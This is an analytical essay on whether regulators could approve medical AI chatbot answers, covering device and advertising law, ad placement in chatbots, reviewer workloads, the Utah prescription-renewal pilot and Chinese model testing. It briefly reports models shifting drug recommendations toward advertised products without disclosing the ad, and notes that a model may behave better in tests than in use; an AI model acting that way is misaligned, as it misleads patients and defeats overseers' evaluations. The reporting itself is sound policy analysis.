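The exemption covers only software for health professionals, so the CITI Program, which runs compliance training, describes decision support for patients and caregivers as generally "device territory". A program that suggests shingles as the cause of a rash could be exempt when a doctor uses it but count as a device when the patient does. This makes some sense, because a doctor is better placed to spot a bad suggestion.

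The FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions on 6 January 2026. *General Wellness* (2026) replaced a 2019 policy. The agency reissued *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) on 29 January. The earlier decision-support guidance had treated software as a device if it gave a doctor one recommendation instead of several options. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate.

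Chatbots often give a single recommendation, but it is unclear how far the revisions were meant to apply to them. *Digital Health Policy*, a briefing by the law firm Foley & Lardner, presents the guidance as relevant to AI chatbots. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026), also written by lawyers, notes that neither document specifically mentions AI, although the FDA's commissioner said they would promote AI innovation. Developers still have to infer from rules for other software how the FDA would treat a general chatbot.

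Much therefore depends on what the developer says about its product. When OpenAI launched a health section in ChatGPT in January 2026, it said the feature was not for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA could look beyond such a statement to the product's design, but it is less clear how much weight it would give to people asking about their symptoms anyway.

China also starts from the maker's intention. According to the China chapter of Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2026* (2026), written by the law firm Zhong Lun, software for diagnosis, treatment or monitoring is a device, while products that make no medical claims are ordinary consumer goods. Companies that are unsure can ask the drug regulator for a classification. Inspectors often find regulated software presented by its maker as a wellness app, and advertising officials have acted against misleading phrases such as "AI doctor".

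Chinese rules on online medical care also forbid AI from replacing doctors in diagnosing or prescribing. That restriction depends on what the software does, so a provider can't escape it by describing the product differently. But it was written for licensed online care, and lawyers at Zhong Lun consider the treatment of generative models unsettled even inside hospitals. A symptom checker in an online hospital could fall under four sets of rules, including those on personal data and recommendation algorithms.

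The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment. Officials can determine that purpose from the label, instructions and sales material. The regulation's preamble excludes general-purpose software, even when it is used in a hospital, and software for lifestyle and well-being. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017, in a case about French prescribing software, that a program is a device if it uses a patient's data to warn of contraindications, interactions or excessive doses. Unlike Congress, EU lawmakers made no general exception for software that advises doctors, so whether software is meant for doctors or patients matters less in the EU than in the US.

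People who sue may not need to prove what the maker intended. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health. Licensing law is about whether someone practised medicine without permission, so a disclaimer may protect the company less than it does under device law.

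### Five answers

Five requests to one general chatbot show how these rules would work in practice.

The easiest case is a paid recommendation, as when a user asks what helps with hay fever and the chatbot names a brand because its maker has paid for the mention. In the EU, the reply would count as advertising because it promotes a medicine, and the exemption for correspondence does not fit because the user had not asked about that product. US law would also treat a paid mention as advertising. Shanghai is less certain because it exempts private messages, but the maker is paying to reach anyone who asks, which is an unspecified audience.

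Another user says that their chest has felt tight since yesterday and asks whether it can wait until Monday. If the answer names no product and nobody has paid for it, it is not advertising in any of the three systems. If the chatbot told the user to chew an aspirin, the answer would lose the EU exemption for health information that doesn't refer to medicines, but it would count as advertising only if someone had designed it to promote aspirin. Device law would cover a product sold for judging symptoms, but probably not a general chatbot. A wrong answer could kill the user, yet existing law regulates it less than a paid mention of a hay fever tablet.

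A request to compare magnesium and valerian for sleep is harder to classify, because the same answer could be legal from one chatbot and illegal from another. EU rules on health claims apply to commercial communications, so they would bind the chatbot of a shop that sells both products. That chatbot could not say that valerian improves sleep unless a transitional rule allowed it, while an independent chatbot could. In the US, if a shop's chatbot recommended magnesium as a treatment for insomnia, the supplement could legally become an unapproved drug. A regulator would need to know who runs the chatbot and whether they earn anything from the sale. A general chatbot that takes a commission would fall somewhere between the shop's chatbot and the independent one.

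Suppose a novelist asks an AI for a scene in which a nurse tells a father how much paracetamol to give a two-year-old. The scene is neither advertising nor the work of a medical device, but the dose could be wrong, and a real parent could follow it. A category defined by subject would include this scene and much ordinary hospital drama. If the category depended on the user's stated purpose, anyone could avoid the rule by asking for a story.

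The last user wants to feel less tired and gets advice to take a walk after dinner. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* explains how US rules would treat low-risk software that gives such tips. If the advice is unrelated to disease, the software is not a device. If the maker links a healthy lifestyle to reducing the risk or impact of a chronic disease, such as type 2 diabetes, the software may be a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the rules. Advice to skip an insulin dose after the walk would fall outside both categories. A chatbot could give all three kinds of advice in one conversation, but the FDA categorizes products as if each had a stable purpose.

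### Advertising beside the answer

AI companies have had to draw a similar line for their own advertising. When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, its announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics".

It soon narrowed that promise. Since April, medical advice has no longer been off limits to ads by default, according to the change log in OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026). OpenAI still excludes conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, and those that show a particular person in serious mental distress. An ad may still be allowed when illness is mentioned only in passing. Presenting a conversation as fiction does not automatically make it eligible. A general question about dry skin could probably carry an ad, while a mother's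 account of her son's seizures should not. It is less clear whether an ad should appear when a user mentions their own mild eczema.

OpenAI also restricts who may advertise. It considers health advertisers in the United States case by case, in categories such as dietary supplements, dental care, medical tests and hospitals. Prescription drugs are not among them, but disease-awareness campaigns are, so a drug company could advertise through one. *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) reported that WebMD Ignite, a health marketing business, began offering ChatGPT advertising to eligible American hospital groups in November 2026.

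OpenAI's procedure for advertisements is a private form of prior approval. Before an advertisement runs, OpenAI checks it, the advertiser and the linked page, mostly with automated systems and some human review. It then decides whether each conversation is suitable for advertising. The advertisement has a fixed text and an identified applicant, as in China, but the AI answer above it does not go through this procedure.

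SE Ranking, which sells advertising data, tested 50,006 commercial US prompts in July and found ads on 28.69% of those it classed as healthcare, compared with 25.94% overall. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) cautions that SE Ranking did not publish the prompts, and that a shopping question about healthcare differs from a personal health conversation. The figures therefore do not show that OpenAI broke its own rules.

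Google's help page *About ads and AI Overviews* said in July 2026 that the company did not show healthcare ads in the AI summaries above its search results. In October, Google began testing healthcare ads in the US, including ads for prescription drugs, both in those summaries and in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search. *Google Ads For AI Mode & AI Overviews May Show Pharmaceutical Drugs* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that the ads are labelled "Sponsored", though Schwartz looked for some and found none. Search Engine Land's *Google begins testing healthcare ads in AI Mode* quotes a Google representative describing the test as small. Anthropic, by contrast, said in February 2026 that it would keep ads out of its chatbot, Claude.

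A drug company in Google's test would still have to send the FDA a copy of its ad, but the FDA would not receive the answer beside it. Google uses both the question and the summary's content to choose an ad, so an ad for a migraine tablet could appear next to a paragraph on why such tablets work. A user might take the two together as a stronger claim than the company could make in the ad alone.

Advertising could also change the answer. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at Harvard and Mount Sinai gave 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic 33 medical cases and asked them to choose one of four drugs. When a clearly labelled ad preceded the case, the models chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time, up from 35%. A French summary, *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude* (2026), adds that the effect exceeded 20 percentage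 points for Google's models, while the three most advanced Claude models showed no clear effect. Only 29.9% of answers mentioned the ad.

The ads changed which acceptable drug the models recommended, but did not lead them to recommend unsuitable treatments or unproven supplements. An official who checked one answer against the approved label would therefore have found nothing wrong with it.

The experiment put the ad directly into the model's input. OpenAI says that its chat model cannot see an ad unless the user chooses to ask about it, and that advertisers cannot influence the answer. If that separation works, OpenAI's chat model avoids the danger found in the study during ordinary use. The danger remains for services that put ads into the model's input, and possibly for models that read web pages containing promotional text.

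### Finding the medical conversations

Software called a classifier would have to apply whatever definition a government chose, because nobody could read every conversation first. OpenAI's placement system takes into account the subject of a conversation, whether that subject is central to it, and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published how often its system correctly recognises a medical conversation.

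A single accuracy figure would not be enough to judge a classifier that identifies medical conversations. Suppose 50,000 of a million conversations are medical, and the classifier catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would correctly flag 47,500 medical conversations and miss 2,500, but it would also flag 47,500 that are not medical, so half of its flags would be wrong. A stricter setting might cut the false flags to 9,500 but catch only 80% of the medical conversations, missing 10,000.

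A provider can be cautious about where it shows ads, because wrongly flagging a conversation as medical only loses it the chance to show one. Under an approval rule, the same mistake could delay an answer about a recipe or a school essay. Failing to flag a medical conversation would be more serious, because the user would get an unreviewed answer and believe someone had checked it.

Some messages are medical only because of what came earlier in the conversation. A user might mention taking warfarin, a blood thinner, and later ask for dinner ideas with plenty of spinach. The request looks like a cooking question, but spinach is rich in vitamin K, and a sudden increase in vitamin K intake can weaken the drug's effect. A classifier given only the latest message would almost certainly miss this, so it would need the whole conversation.

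Measuring the error rate also requires people to agree on the right labels. Doctors, lawyers and novelists might well disagree about the nurse's scene or the walk after dinner, so two classifiers with the same published accuracy could be applying different rules.

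## Can a regulator approve AI outputs one by one?

Even a perfect classifier would only identify the medical answers a regulator needs to read. Reading them all would take hundreds of thousands of people, and even with enough staff, a reviewer often couldn't tell from an answer alone whether it was right for the person who asked.

### How many health answers there are

No public body counts the health answers that chatbots give. Most available figures come from companies, and they count different things. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about healthcare. The number of answers must be higher, since many people ask more than one question. OpenAI also reports "billions" of health messages a week. If that means two billion, and half are ChatGPT's replies, the chatbot writes about 140 million health answers a day.

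Microsoft's *Introducing Copilot Health* reports over 50 million health questions a day across the company's consumer products, a count that may include web searches as well as chats. In China, Ant Group's health app was answering more than 5 million questions a day in late 2025, according to FF News' *Ant Group Announces Major Upgrades to Its 15-Million-MAU AI Health App AQ*.

Use is also growing quickly. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in July that more than 300 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health, up from 230 million in January (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*).

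The best independent evidence is Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, a study of 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American volunteers shared with researchers. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of them, more than any other subject. A classifier run over every conversation found health content, including emotional support, in 22%. A regulator's workload could therefore double depending on which definition it chose.

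### The reviewer arithmetic

Suppose a regulator had to approve 40 million answers a day, a low estimate for ChatGPT alone, and spent three minutes on each. The work would take two million hours a day, or 250,000 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Covering weekends with staff who work five days a week would raise the number to 350,000, before allowing for holidays and illness. At an assumed $50 an hour, each check would cost $2.50 and the whole operation about $36 billion a year. With 140 million answers a day, each day's shift would need nearly 900,000 reviewers.

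Advertising regulators deal with far fewer items than chatbots could produce. At 40 million answers a day, chatbots would take 36 seconds to match the 16,569 applications that Shanghai received in 2020, and under two minutes to match the 49,000 promotional items that American drug companies prepare for consumers each year. The FDA had seven reviewers for that consumer material in 2008.

Three minutes is also a short time for a medical check, because reading a 300-word answer takes more than a minute and leaves less than two to compare a dose with the approved label. By comparison, the FDA has a 45-day target for reviewing drug launch campaigns, which it met for most of the 13 reviews it completed between October 2023 and March 2024.

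A regulator could shrink the task by reviewing only the riskier answers. *How people use Copilot for Health*, by Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, analysed over 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot from January 2026 and found that nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions. If the same share of the 40 million answers did, reviewing only those would take about 50,000 people. Reviewing one answer in a thousand would take 250 people, which a government could afford. But the most dangerous answers are often the ones people need fastest, and they depend most on details about the patient.

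### Answers that serve one person once

A Chinese official approves the antifungal video once, and the company can show it to millions of people for as long as the approval lasts. A chatbot usually writes an answer for one person and may never produce the same text again, so the regulator would have to pay for a full check of each answer.

One remedy is to store approved answers and give them to everyone who asks the same question. This works for general questions such as "What is a normal resting heart rate?", and about 40% of the Copilot health conversations sought general information. But Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that even these conversations concentrated on specific treatments and conditions, which they took as a sign that many more people were asking about their own health than the one in five who said so.

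### The patient's details

A reviewer who sees only the sentence "You can take ibuprofen for the pain" cannot approve or refuse it, because it is reasonable advice for most healthy adults but bad advice for someone with kidney disease.

Chatbots now use more of these details. Since July 2026, American users have been able to connect their medical records to ChatGPT, which can then consider their medicines, test results and recent appointments. OpenAI first tested this in a separate health area, but more than 70% of the testers' health conversations took place elsewhere, for example while they were planning meals. It therefore let users draw on their records in any conversation.

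A reviewer would need the same medical records the chatbot used to judge its answer. Someone who lets a chatbot read a test result has not agreed to show it to a government official, and many people would probably stop asking about embarrassing or stigmatised conditions if an official read every answer. The records can also mislead the reviewer. OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on a user's list after the user has stopped taking it.

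Sometimes a user's records are the wrong ones because the question is about someone else. When a mother asks how much of a medicine to give her son, for example, her own records do not contain his weight. In the Copilot study, one in seven personal health queries concerned somebody else, such as a child, a parent or a partner. EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 Americans sent ChatGPT more than 40 million messages a week about other people's healthcare.

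### Later messages and newer models

Suppose an adult with a headache asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to take. It replies that the usual dose is two 500 mg tablets up to four times a day, and a reviewer approves this. An hour later the same person asks about the dose of a cold remedy, and another reviewer approves an answer that matches the remedy's label. Many cold remedies contain paracetamol, so someone who follows both answers could take too much, even though each reviewer was right to approve the answer they saw.

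The second reviewer would have caught the problem by reading the whole conversation, but this takes time. If a different person reviews each answer and reads everything before it, the reviewers of a ten-answer conversation read 55 answers in total (1 + 2 + … + 10). One reviewer could follow the conversation from start to finish, but would spend much of the day waiting for the user to type.

Developers also replace the model itself. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) reported that a new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care, asking for missing information and explaining uncertainty. Five weeks later, OpenAI announced that every model in its next series, GPT-5.6, beat GPT-5.5 on a test of difficult health tasks. Paying customers had GPT-5.6 Sol while free users had GPT-5.5 Instant, so two people could ask the same question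 on the same day and get answers from different models.

A stored answer keeps its approved wording when the model changes. But a regulator who had approved thousands of live answers from the old model would know little about the new model's answers. The regulator could require permission for model changes, as China does for changes to advertisements, but users would then wait longer for a model that is better at spotting emergencies.

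### The cost of waiting

OpenAI describes the case of Ayrin Santoso, a tax professional in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia suddenly lost vision. The family blamed fatigue, but ChatGPT warned that the cause could be dangerously high blood pressure and possibly a stroke. Her mother measured her blood pressure, went to hospital and later recovered 95% of the vision in the affected eye. The case shows why a correct answer can lose most of its value within hours, but not how often such warnings are right, because companies tend to publish their successes.

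A simple comparison shows when a check is worth the wait. Let e be the share of answers that are dangerously wrong, c the share of those that a reviewer catches, H the harm that a wrong answer does, and D the average harm from the delay. Review then reduces harm only if

e × c × H > D.

If 1% of answers are dangerously wrong and reviewers catch 80% of those, review stops one dangerous answer in every 125 it checks. Because every patient has to wait, review does more good than harm only if the delay does less than 1/125 of the harm that a wrong answer does. Review fails this test for a patient with a possible stroke, since waiting can be as harmful as bad advice, but easily passes it for a patient deciding whether to have a knee operation next spring.

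Reviewers would also have to work at night. Seven in ten American health conversations with ChatGPT take place outside 8 am to 5 pm. The Copilot study found that questions about symptoms increase in the evening and at night, and in the Rutgers study health's share of all conversations peaked around 5 to 6 am. A parent who has to wait an hour for an answer before dawn will probably search the web instead and read something that nobody has checked.

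### Advertisements that AI writes

AI-written advertising is closer to what approval systems were designed for, since it has an identified advertiser and a product with a label. Increasingly, an advertiser supplies a product page, a few pictures and a budget, and the advertising platform's software writes headlines, creates backgrounds and combines the parts. The software shows different versions to different people, records who clicks, and uses the successful versions more often. Ten headlines, five pictures and four closing lines make 200 versions, and the software can keep writing new ones.

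If the antifungal cream's maker wanted to do this in Shanghai, it would face two official aims that are in tension. In guidance issued on 31 December 2025, Shanghai's market regulator encourages internet platforms to use generative AI to produce more varied advertising more quickly, but keeps the ban on running a medical advertisement that differs from the approved version.

A company can follow both parts by using AI before it applies. It could generate 200 versions and submit the best three. After approval, the platform may choose which of the three to show each viewer, but it may not rewrite them beyond small format changes such as a new background colour. The company loses the continual rewriting that makes these tools attractive to advertisers.

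The company could instead apply for approval of all 200 versions. The regulator charges no fee, so most of the work would fall on officials. One campaign would generate about three working days of applications at the city's 2020 rate, and most of the versions would be nearly identical. If a hundred companies did this, their applications would exceed the city's total for 2020.

Shanghai also wants platforms to combine AI screening with human review and spot checks, and to test their advertising algorithms regularly to keep generated content under control. These measures would help catch altered advertisements, but they don't replace the approval number.

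American companies would only have to file each new version with the FDA. One submission can contain several items, so a company could file 200 finished versions together. Filing text that a platform writes for each viewer when the ad is displayed would be much harder.

Drug companies usually have their own prior approval process, in which medical, legal and regulatory specialists check each promotional piece against the label and the evidence before it leaves the company. If three specialists each spend half an hour on each of 200 versions, the review takes 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks for one person. Independent figures on how these teams are coping with AI-written material are hard to find because companies rarely publish their workloads. But a company that saves days of writing by using AI could easily spend more time than that on checking.

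An advertiser can solve the problem by making fewer versions, though it would lose some clicks, but a chatbot that gave everybody the same answer would lose much of what makes it useful to patients.

### What a regulator could still approve

Approving individual items remains practical when there are few of them, many people will see each one, the wording stays fixed, and nobody is waiting for the text during review. Some material that people receive from AI systems meets all these conditions.

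| Output | Number of items | Reused | Fixed wording | Can wait for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written answer card | Thousands | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Standard message about emergency symptoms | Dozens | Yes | Yes | Yes, if written in advance |
| Finished advertisement or leaflet drafted with AI | Few per campaign | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advertisement rewritten for each viewer | Unlimited | Rarely | No | No |
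| Answer based on a user's symptoms and records | Unlimited | Rarely | No | Often not |

Microsoft's Copilot Health already uses material of the first kind. According to Fortune (2026), it shows answer cards written by experts at Harvard Health, the publishing arm of Harvard's medical school. If a regulator had to approve 5,000 such cards and spent an hour on each, the work would take three people about a year. If 100,000 people read a card, that hour comes to less than a twentieth of a second of checking per reader, compared with three minutes for an answer that one person reads once.

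Emergency messages are also good candidates for prior approval. A regulator could spend weeks reviewing and approving a short text that tells people with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance, and a chatbot could then display it immediately while composing the rest of its answer.

The approved text would have to appear word for word, perhaps with an approval number like those on Chinese medical advertisements. If the chatbot summarised a card in its own words, it would produce text that no official had seen. The software also selects which card to show. If a parent asked about a six-week-old baby with a fever, it might show a card about fever in adults, which recommends rest and fluids. A baby of that age with a fever needs a doctor urgently. Approving the text of each card would not prevent this mistake, so the regulator would also need to test how the software chooses between cards.

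## What could be approved instead of each output?

Regulators who cannot read every answer could approve something that changes less often, such as a set of prewritten texts, a whole AI system or the settings of a filter. They could also leave the decision to a doctor or therapist, for every case or only until a system has established a track record.

### Approved texts and templates

The option closest to advertising approval is a chatbot that can show only approved answer cards. As with the EU's list of permitted claims, one decision covers any number of uses.

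Woebot, an American mental health app, worked much like this, although the company's staff wrote its texts and no regulator had approved them. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile tested it in *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression and Anxiety* (2017), giving the app to about half of 70 young adults and an e-book about depression to the rest. After two weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen more among the app's users. The trial was small and short, and Darcy had founded the company that made the app.

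Choosing the right text proved harder than writing it. For *Child advice chatbots fail to spot sexual abuse* (2018), BBC News messaged Woebot posing as a 12-year-old who was being abused. The app replied with a stock compliment on how much the user cared about connection. The same reply might have comforted someone who had quarrelled with a friend. Tests of how the software chooses its texts would therefore need to include the kinds of messages users really send.

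A template can cover more cases than a fixed text. For example, a regulator could approve the sentence "For a child weighing __ kg, give __ ml of this syrup", along with the dosing formula and the lowest and highest weights. For weights from 5 to 40 kg in half-kilogram steps, the template has only 71 possible answers for each syrup, which an official could check in a morning. The dose could still be wrong if the parent types the weight in pounds or forgets to mention a cold remedy that contains the same drug.

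Users also have to accept a more limited product. Woebot closed its app in June 2025, and Darcy told the health news site STAT that this was largely because of the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation. By then general chatbots would discuss almost anything without such authorisation. If a government approved a narrow chatbot but didn't require approval for general ones, people with awkward questions would probably use the general ones instead.

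### A professional's signature

Illinois relies on licensed professionals instead. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, a therapist may use an AI-written treatment plan only after reviewing and approving it. AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions on its own or detect emotions. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The governor signed the law on 1 August 2025, according to Ceriotti and Fowler's *Illinois Passes Legislation on Using AI in Delivering Mental Health Services*.

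The Illinois act uses sign-off only for documents that can wait. A conversation can't stop for a signature after every sentence, so the act bans AI from therapeutic communication altogether, and it defines that term broadly enough to include offering empathy to a distressed client.

A therapist can judge a plan better than a government reviewer can, because the therapist knows the client and has the records. The act also makes the therapist fully responsible for what the AI system produces. Reviewing adds little work for a therapist who would have written the plan anyway, since five minutes on each of 25 plans a week comes to about two hours. But many people ask a chatbot because they have no therapist, and having professionals sign every answer they receive would take as many people as having officials approve each one.

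A signature protects the client only if the signer notices mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 45%. The effect may be smaller for treatment plans, but a busy therapist could easily approve a plan they would never have written.

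The act also exempts publicly available self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. The provider of a general chatbot could argue that its product is self-help, even if its conversations resemble therapy. If a court disagreed, the provider could still raise the free-speech objections that *Chiles v. Salazar* has strengthened.

### Staged release in Utah

Utah is testing a combination of sign-off and autonomy. In January 2026 the state allowed Doctronic, a company with an AI health assistant, to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements for the pilot and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

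The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the procedure. For example, a patient who has run out of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, proves their identity and sends a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records, for a more recent prescription. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests.

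If everything fits the clinical guidelines, the system sends the renewal to the patient's pharmacy and tells the pharmacist that it came from AI. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. The system may not start a new drug or change a dose, and it may renew only the 192 drugs on a fixed list, which excludes controlled substances.

Doctors check less as the number of patients grows:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
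|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class during the first phase, while the agreement specifies 250 patients in total. The list has nine classes, so 250 in each would mean 2,250 reviews. If 250 patients were spread evenly over the list, only six or seven would be taking any of its five anti-clotting drugs. A mistake with those drugs can cause serious bleeding, so a count for each class would be much safer.

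### What the Utah pilot found

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate for 97% of the recommendations. In every 100 requests, the system recommended about two renewals that neither doctor would have approved on the information it had gathered.

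The system referred the other 28% of cases to a doctor. Doctors considered 31% of the clinical referrals overly cautious. The two doctors also sometimes disagreed, so the same renewal could pass or fail sign-off depending on who reviewed it.

According to an earlier update on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page, nobody had reported a serious safety incident in roughly three months. Doctronic rated the cases of disagreement as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who attacked the system found possible weaknesses, though the state thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The state did not yet have solid evidence of benefits.

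These results are encouraging, but the sample was small and Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing. Slides from the State of Utah list later changes, including outside validation of the data, clearer liability terms, the removal of one drug from the list and better access to health records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) had examined access to records in May. Access matters because a patient on lisinopril may remember having a kidney test without knowing the result.

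The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system had gone live, and in April it called for an immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill. Public Citizen (2026) warned that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) called the safeguards meaningful.

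The later phases may turn out looser than planned. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in the second phase, which would mean about 100 reviews instead of the agreement's 1,000. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz also said the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Progress through the phases depends on the number of patients, even if the software changes, so a company could complete the early phases with a version that approves fewer renewals and then switch to one that approves more. A regulator could prevent this by sending every major update back to the first phase.

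Staged release also encourages expansion. The Utah Department of Commerce has approved a similar pilot for psychiatric drugs by the company Legion, with a hard stop if the system detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. Utah had pilots with four companies by October (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Mello warned in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use of AI in health care tends to lead quickly to much wider use.

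### Approving a whole system

China comes closest to approving general chatbots as systems. Providers whose services can influence public opinion must assess the services' safety and file them with the internet regulator before offering them to the public. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials also test the models with batches of questions. Apps built on a filed model must display the model's name and filing number, much as a Chinese medical advertisement displays its approval number.

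The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025, sets out the tests. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from incitement and discrimination to breaches of privacy. Testers draw at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. They also ask the system at least 300 questions it should refuse and at least 300 it should answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the first group and no more than 5% of the second.

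The standard lists medical information as a use that needs stronger protection, but a provider could pass while giving poor medical answers. The question bank needs only 20 questions on grossly inaccurate content and 20 on unhelpful content, and none of these has to concern medicine. A random half of a 2,000-question bank would include about 20 of the 40. A system could fail all 20 and still score 98%, well above the pass mark.

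Providers must repeat the assessment after important updates. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that translated the standard, thinks it is unclear how far China can enforce the standard's stricter parts, given how fiercely companies compete and how quickly they replace models.

The FDA approves medical AI products with much narrower tasks. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the back of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. The software tells the patient either to see an eye specialist or to be tested again in 12 months. In a trial of 900 patients at 10 clinics, it detected about 87% of those with the disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those without it. An official who approves an advertisement expects every sentence in it to be right, whereas the FDA accepted that IDx-DR would miss about one in eight patients with the disease, because the trial had measured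 the error and the agency judged the benefit to be greater.

Most devices reach the American market through clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. Software changes more often than hardware, so in December 2022 Congress let companies agree on changes with the FDA in advance. The company submits a plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what could go wrong. Once the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

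Shanghai's list of permitted format changes works the same way, but the American plans can also cover how the product performs. For example, IDx-DR's maker might retrain it to read pictures from another camera. The method suits a company that can describe its changes in advance. A chatbot provider that replaces its whole model every few months would struggle to predict how millions of answers will differ.

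### What a sample can prove

Approving a system depends on testing a sample of its answers. Suppose testers draw 3,000 health answers at random and find no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance drops to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most about 0.1%. When no answers fail, dividing 3 by the number tested gives approximately the same limit.

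A rate of 0.1% sounds low, but it would still mean 40,000 bad answers a day among the 40 million that the previous section assumed for ChatGPT. The true number could be far smaller, and the sample cannot tell. Larger samples narrow the range slowly:

| Clean answers in a row | Highest likely failure rate | Bad answers a day this allows in 40 million | Review time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
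| 250 | 1.2% | 480,000 | 12.5 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 120,000 | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 40,000 | 150 hours |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 40 | 150,000 hours |

The review in the last row would take about 75 people a full year, and they would have to start again when the provider changed the model. The first row matches Utah's initial batch of 250 decisions. Even if doctors had found no errors in that batch, up to about one renewal in 80 could still have been wrong.

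The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every bad answer and that the sample resembles ordinary use. Rare cases cause the most trouble. If one health question in 1,000 concerns a baby under three months old, a sample of 3,000 will contain about three. Testers would need to collect extra questions about babies, pregnant women and people with kidney disease, and report a separate failure rate for each group.

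Sampling is better for detecting that a system has changed. Nineteen reviewers could read 3,000 answers every day. If an update raised the failure rate from 0.1% to 1%, they would find about 30 bad answers a day instead of about three, and would notice almost at once. A regulator could therefore combine a modest test before release with daily sampling afterwards.

### An FDA for AI

Some proposals would go beyond health and require government approval for the most advanced AI models (frontier models). *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines whether the FDA's method would suit these models. It defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a veto, so a company may not proceed until the regulator has judged the test results.

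They argue that the method works for drugs because several conditions hold. A drug is a definite product made by a known company. Regulators know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can measure them in large trials. They can also see that the trials are taking place, and unapproved drugs are hard to sell on a large scale.

Frontier AI meets few of these conditions so far. Anyone with access to a model's weights can train it further and change its behaviour, so it is unclear when a modified model counts as a new product. The company offering a model to the public may not have built it, and may lack the information to test it properly. Some of the feared harms have never happened, so nobody can estimate how likely they are. A model may also behave better in tests than in use.

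Carpenter and Ezell write that approval is still possible despite these problems. American drug regulation took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let officials act only against products already on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove effectiveness until 1962. Even a mature system has gaps. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 required follow-up studies.

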